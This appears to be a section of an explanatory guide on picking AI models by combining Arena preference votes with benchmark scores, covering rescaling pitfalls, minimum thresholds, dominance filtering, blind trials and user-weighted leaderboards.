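The best model on each measure gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose model A has an arena rating of 1500 and a test score of 50, model B has 1480 and 55, and both measures count equally. The third model on the shortlist is either C, with 1400 and 40, or D, with 1470 and 20.

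| Shortlist | Model | Votes, rescaled | Tests, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| | B | 0.80 | 1.00 | **0.90** |
| A, B and D | A | 1.00 | 0.86 | **0.93** |
| | B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Replacing the third model, C, with D changes the winner from B to A, even though A and B are unchanged and C and D each come last on both measures.

The reversal happens because the weakest model determines how much each point counts. With C on the list, the ratings span 100 points and the test scores span 15, so one test point is worth 100/15, or 6.7 rating points. With D, it is worth only 30/35, or 0.86. A leads B by 20 rating points and trails by 5 test points, so B wins whenever a test point is worth more than 4 rating points, which is true with C but not with D.

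A buyer can avoid this by deciding in advance how many rating points one test point is worth. If it is always worth 5, B beats A whatever else is on the list. Choosing this rate is hard, but rescaling also sets a rate, one that doesn't depend on the buyer's needs.

Even with a fixed rate, an average lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on the other. That is reasonable if the buyer would accept a somewhat less pleasant model that does somewhat better work, but it is a poor rule if a low test score means the model often gets a customer's tax wrong.

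In that case, the buyer can set a minimum on one measure and rank the models that meet it on the other. With a minimum test score of 45, A and B both qualify and A wins on votes, whether the third model is C or D. With a minimum of 52, only B qualifies. The buyer should set the minimum on the measure where a low score would do the most harm.

This method is sensitive to small differences near the minimum. Evaluators also change their tests, so a minimum makes sense only for a particular version of an index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each in September. Four weeks later, on version 5 of the index, Argon had 50 and Astra had 57. A buyer who required 52 points would have accepted Argon in September and rejected it in October.

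The third method is to keep every model that no rival beats on both measures. In the example, this keeps A and B and removes C and D. Here are four real models, with November arena ratings, mostly from IT之家, and version 5 index scores from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Arena text rating | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | at most 1493 | 57 |
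| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1485 | 46 |

Argon and Opus 5.5 both stay on the list because each beats the other on one measure. Argon's higher rating corresponds to winning about 52% of votes against Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 scores 8 points higher on the index. Opus 5.5 beats Astra on both measures, but its lead on the index is only one point, which could easily be chance. The effort settings also differ, since Opus 5.5 ran at high effort on Arena and at maximum effort on the index. A cautious buyer would therefore keep Astra on the list and drop only Kimi K3.1 Pro.

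Removing every model that another model beats on all measures doesn't require the buyer to weight the measures, but it doesn't choose a winner and becomes less useful as the buyer adds measures. If 20 models had unrelated scores, between three and four would remain on average with two measures, and about seven with three. A third measure can still be worth adding. GPT-6.1 Sol scores below Opus 5.5 on both votes and tests, but it cost about an eighth as much per task on the index, so it would stay on the list if price were the third measure.

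### What a disagreement suggests

A buyer should check whether a disagreement between votes and tests applies to their kind of work before trying to explain it. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro topped the Intelligence Index in early 2026 but came seventh in coding on Arena. It also scored only 40% on GDPval-AA, a structured test of professional work that is part of the index, against 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That score would have given a company that needed office documents a reason for caution.

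A model that voters like but that does poorly on tests may write well enough to hide its mistakes. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 Arena battles over mathematics questions with a definite answer, using two language models to check the responses. In 23% of these battles, only one response was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, so something other than the answer must have influenced them.

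Alternatively, the tests may underestimate the model or measure abilities the buyer doesn't need. A refusal or an answer in the wrong format can score zero. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's standing fell significantly in June 2026 when evaluators counted refusals as failures.

The most useful check is to read a sample of the failed answers, if the evaluator publishes them, and sort them into wrong answers, refusals and formatting errors. If most are wrong answers on work like the buyer's, the low score is a real warning. If the failed answers are private, the buyer can have someone fact-check the model's answers to the buyer's own questions.

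**A model that does well on tests but poorly with voters** may do good work but present it badly. GPT-6 Astra, which ranks much higher on the index than in Arena's text votes, shows some signs of this. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored about 90 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase. Its rubric scores and analysis improved considerably, but its presentation score fell. These judgments come from language models and concern long documents, so they are only indirect evidence of what Arena's voters disliked.

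Other explanations are that the developer trained the model for the tests, or that the tests are much harder than most visitors' requests. A buyer can check the first explanation with questions that have never been online. The buyer can also check whether presentation is the problem by telling the model what length, tone and layout to use and then repeating the comparison. If people now like its answers, the instruction has solved the problem. If not, the cause is probably something else, such as the model misunderstanding requests.

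### A blind trial on the buyer's own tasks

A blind trial can settle many of these questions because it uses the buyer's own tasks and judges. Suppose a company writes business plans for small firms, like the one for the grooming van, and is choosing between two models. It could proceed as follows:

1. Take a random sample of 100 recent requests, including the easy ones.
2. Give both models the same instructions, tools and files that the finished product will use.
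3. Remove the models' names, shuffle the order, and ask the people who will use the plans which one they prefer.
4. Have someone else check each plan against a list of requirements written in advance, such as whether the monthly costs add up.

The company should keep the results of steps 3 and 4 separate, because combining them would hide any disagreement between preference and accuracy.

With 100 comparisons and no ties, a model has to win about 61 for the result to be unlikely by chance. Reliably detecting a true preference of 55% would take about 800 comparisons, and detecting a 15-point lead on Arena would take about 4,000. A small trial therefore can't confirm a narrow lead on a leaderboard, but it can detect a preference large enough to matter to the company.

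Checks for errors may need fewer tasks. Suppose both models pass on 70 plans and both fail on 15. Of the other 15, the first model alone passes on 12 and the second alone on 3. If the models were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

If customers prefer the model that makes more mistakes, the company can rerun the trial after prompting the more accurate one to use the other's format. This is usually easier than finding every mistake in the more popular model's plans. The company should also track complaints and corrections after launch, because the trial, like the one OpenAI relied on in April 2025, records only first impressions.

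### Leaderboards with weights that users set

A company that can't run its own trial can at least adjust a public ranking to its needs. Dynaboard, from 2021, let users set their own weights for measures such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency. Jung and colleagues apply the same idea to Arena votes, with weights for different kinds of prompt.

The 135,634 judgments fall into 8 broad topics, 53 categories and 400 narrow subcategories. Users choose the categories that match their work, give some of them double weight, and see the ranking change. They can also read the prompts in each category, which helps because a label such as "education" could cover both school algebra and advanced research.

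About 30% of the prompts concern software or AI, so these topics strongly influence the overall ranking. The rankings in some categories are quite different. The correlation with the overall ranking is only 0.60 for data processing and analysis, compared with above 0.93 for home maintenance. None of the eight Claude models is in the overall top 20, but three are in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranks 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30.

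Narrow categories contain few votes. If the judgments were spread evenly, each of the 53 models would have about 97 battles per category, and its rating would have a standard error of about 35 points. In a subcategory, it would have about 13 battles and a standard error of nearly 100 points. Some differences between categories are therefore likely due to chance, though chance is a less convincing explanation when three models from one developer all move up together.

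Jung and colleagues asked ten people with experience of AI models to use the tool to choose a model for a particular job. One had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that a Gemini Pro model did better in the chosen categories. Another ignored a 100% win rate because it came from so few votes. The researchers didn't test whether people chose better models with the tool.

Changing the weights also doesn't correct the votes. If voters miss errors in tax calculations, weighting tax questions more heavily will increase the influence of those mistaken votes. Jung and colleagues suggest letting users choose a different measure for each category, such as correctness for mathematics and votes for creative writing. Their tool doesn't do this yet, because Arena's data contain only preferences.

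Maimon and colleagues propose a similar method for structured tests, which is to estimate which of eight underlying skills a new task requires and then to look for models strong in those skills. Artificial Analysis offers commercial tools for the same purpose. Its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists a recommender that weighs intelligence, speed and cost by the user's priorities, and a service called Optima for building a custom benchmark.

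All these tools depend on users knowing what they need. Jung and colleagues warn that users' choices may reflect narrow goals, an incomplete understanding of the task or their organisation's biases. Users can also keep adjusting the weights until a favourite model ranks first, so it is safer to write the weights down before looking at the ranking.
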